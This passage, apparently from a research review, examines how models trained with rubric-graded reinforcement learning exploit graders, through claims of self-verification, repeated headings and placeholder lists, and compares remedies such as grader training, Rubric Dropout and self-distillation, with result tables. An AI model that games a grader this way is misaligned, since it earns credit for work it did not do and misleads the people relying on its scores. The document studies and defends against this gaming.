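|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, used in the collapsed run | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no grader training | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 160,000 ordinary examples | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with the 20,000 failures added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

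The final grader was almost immune, and its agreement with people barely changed (a kappa of 0.90, against 0.91 without the added failures). But the ordinary examples had already removed most of the problem, and the 20,000 added failures mattered mainly for the worst cases.

Zhao and colleagues dealt only with the openings of answers. They mention that phrases near the end, such as claims of self-verification, might also mislead graders, but leave these to future work. Their method should be easy to adapt by taking real answers, deleting everything except the closing claims, and labeling what remains as failing every content criterion. The training data would also need good answers that end with the same claims, or the grader might learn to fail any answer containing "I checked".

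They also tried a simpler remedy, letting the grader reason first and take a majority vote of five verdicts. Average error rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B but fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for the 72-billion-parameter model. Reasoning first helped graders in Zhu and colleagues' experiment with competition problems, so its value seems to depend on the model and the task.

Hiding the question from the grader worked much better in mathematics than in general reasoning. When Qwen2.5-72B was given only the answer and the reference solution, its error rate on school arithmetic fell from 87.6% to zero. On general reasoning questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and the researchers warn that graders often need to see the question for such tasks.

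A better grader still makes some exploitable errors. In Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison, even GPT-5 gave undeserved credit in about 4% of its verdicts.

### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* leaves the rubric and the grader alone. At each training step, it removes a random share of the criteria from the reward, always keeping at least three:

R = (sum of w_j g_j over the kept criteria) / (sum of w_j over the kept criteria)

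All the answers to a prompt are graded on the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. The selection of criteria changes at the next step, in the hope that a trick that works on one criterion will be less dependable.

Dropout doesn't make the trick unprofitable on average. If the rubric drops each criterion with probability f, an answer's average lead over its group shrinks by the factor 1 − f, but so does every other answer's. GRPO then rescales the rewards, which largely cancels the change. The difference is in the noise:

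variance of the lead = f(1 − f) × (sum of w_j² d_j²)

Here d_j is the answer's lead on criterion j. Suppose two answers each lead their group by eight points and f is 0.5, so each keeps an average lead of four. If the first answer's lead comes entirely from one criterion, the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 64), or 4. If the second leads by one point on each of eight criteria, the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 8), or about 1.4. Dropout therefore makes the first answer's reward vary much more. The researchers offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have shown that it explains their results.

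By the same calculation, a general claim such as "All the requested points are covered" could be free of most of this noise. If it earned a little credit on eight criteria, its reward would be as steady as the reward for doing eight pieces of real work.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they tested the models on different questions and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger reference grader, mark the answers too. The table gives the average reference score between steps 400 and 600.

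| Model size | Medicine: no dropout | Medicine: 30% | Medicine: 50% | Science: no dropout | Science: 30% | Science: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The science gains for the largest model are substantial. The medical gains are small enough to be noise, since the researchers ran every version only once except the 4-billion-parameter medical model with 50% dropout, which they ran twice. One run scored 26.2, the figure in the table, and the other scored 23.1, which is no better than training without dropout.

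Dropout also slows the decline in quality but doesn't stop it. The largest science model peaked near step 200. By step 600, it had lost 21.5 points without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. The peaks were close, at 67.5 and 69.8. A developer who can run a reference grader could get most of the benefit by stopping training at the peak.

At step 600, GPT-4o-mini passed between 87% and 92% of all criteria for the two larger models. It passed between 35% and 54% of all criteria when the reference grader failed them, and failed at most 3.1% when the reference grader passed them. Part of this imbalance arises because GPT-4o-mini failed so few criteria. Even so, in the 8-billion-parameter medical run without dropout, about 47% of its passes were wrong by the reference grader's standard, compared with 20% of its fails.

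These figures cover every kind of undeserved credit. The researchers describe the late answers from training without dropout as mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, much like the outlines Wang and colleagues found. But they didn't count claims of work.

In science, 50% dropout helped the largest model most on criteria that needed analysis. The pass rate for comparisons rose from 41.9% to 55.9%, and for limitations from 52.4% to 64.8%. For criteria that asked for citations, the pass rate was between 0% and 0.8% in every run the researchers broke down by type, with or without dropout. Changing which criteria count can't reinforce proper citations if the model almost never writes them, so a search tool would probably help more.

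Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, so removing one copy may leave another in place. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of being removed, all three are removed together only 12.5% of the time. Block dropout removes similar criteria as a group, which raises the chance of removing all three to 50%. It improved the reference score by 0.8 to 2.8 points in six comparisons. However, the 2.8-point gain comes from repeated runs of the medical model, and ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher in an earlier pair of runs.

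Dropout needs no extra grading and only a small change to the reward. Too much dropout hurts performance, however. At 60%, the largest medical model scored slightly below the version without dropout.

### Learning from a rubric without a grader

On-policy distillation from a teacher that sees the rubric can replace the grader, so a response can't earn marks by claiming to meet a criterion. The teacher can be a copy of the same model with the rubric in its prompt, while the student's prompt leaves it out. This is called self-distillation.

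Distillation doesn't guarantee honest answers, because the student also learns any claims the teacher favours, so it makes sense to rewrite process criteria before showing them to a teacher. Self-distillation is also limited by the model's own ability, since a model that can't derive a Boltzmann distribution may still be unable to when shown the rubric.

Wang and colleagues' distillation run produced few flagged answers, but the run included reinforcement learning with a grader, so it doesn't show how often claims would appear if distillation replaced that training.

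### Which remedy suits which criterion

The best choice depends mostly on whether the rubric writer knows what good work would find, and on whether the work leaves a record.

| Kind of criterion | Example | What to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program can test the result | Handles an empty list | Run the test and ignore what the answer says about it | Covers only the cases someone thought of |
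| The writer knows the right content | Checks for interactions between ibuprofen and warfarin | Ask for the interaction itself, and hide any evidence that would let the grader fill it in | A wrong fact in the rubric penalises good answers |
| The work uses tools | Verifies the sources | Compare the claim with the log | The log may be incomplete |
| The result is open-ended | Considers other explanations | Ask for the explanations and the reasons for rejecting them, and require the grader to quote both | The model can invent plausible reasons |
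| The work is private and has no visible result | Thinks carefully before answering | Remove the criterion, or give it no points | The rubric no longer rewards care directly |
| The criterion concerns general quality | Is clear and well organised | Use a grader trained on human verdicts, and drop repeated criteria as a group | Some undeserved credit remains |
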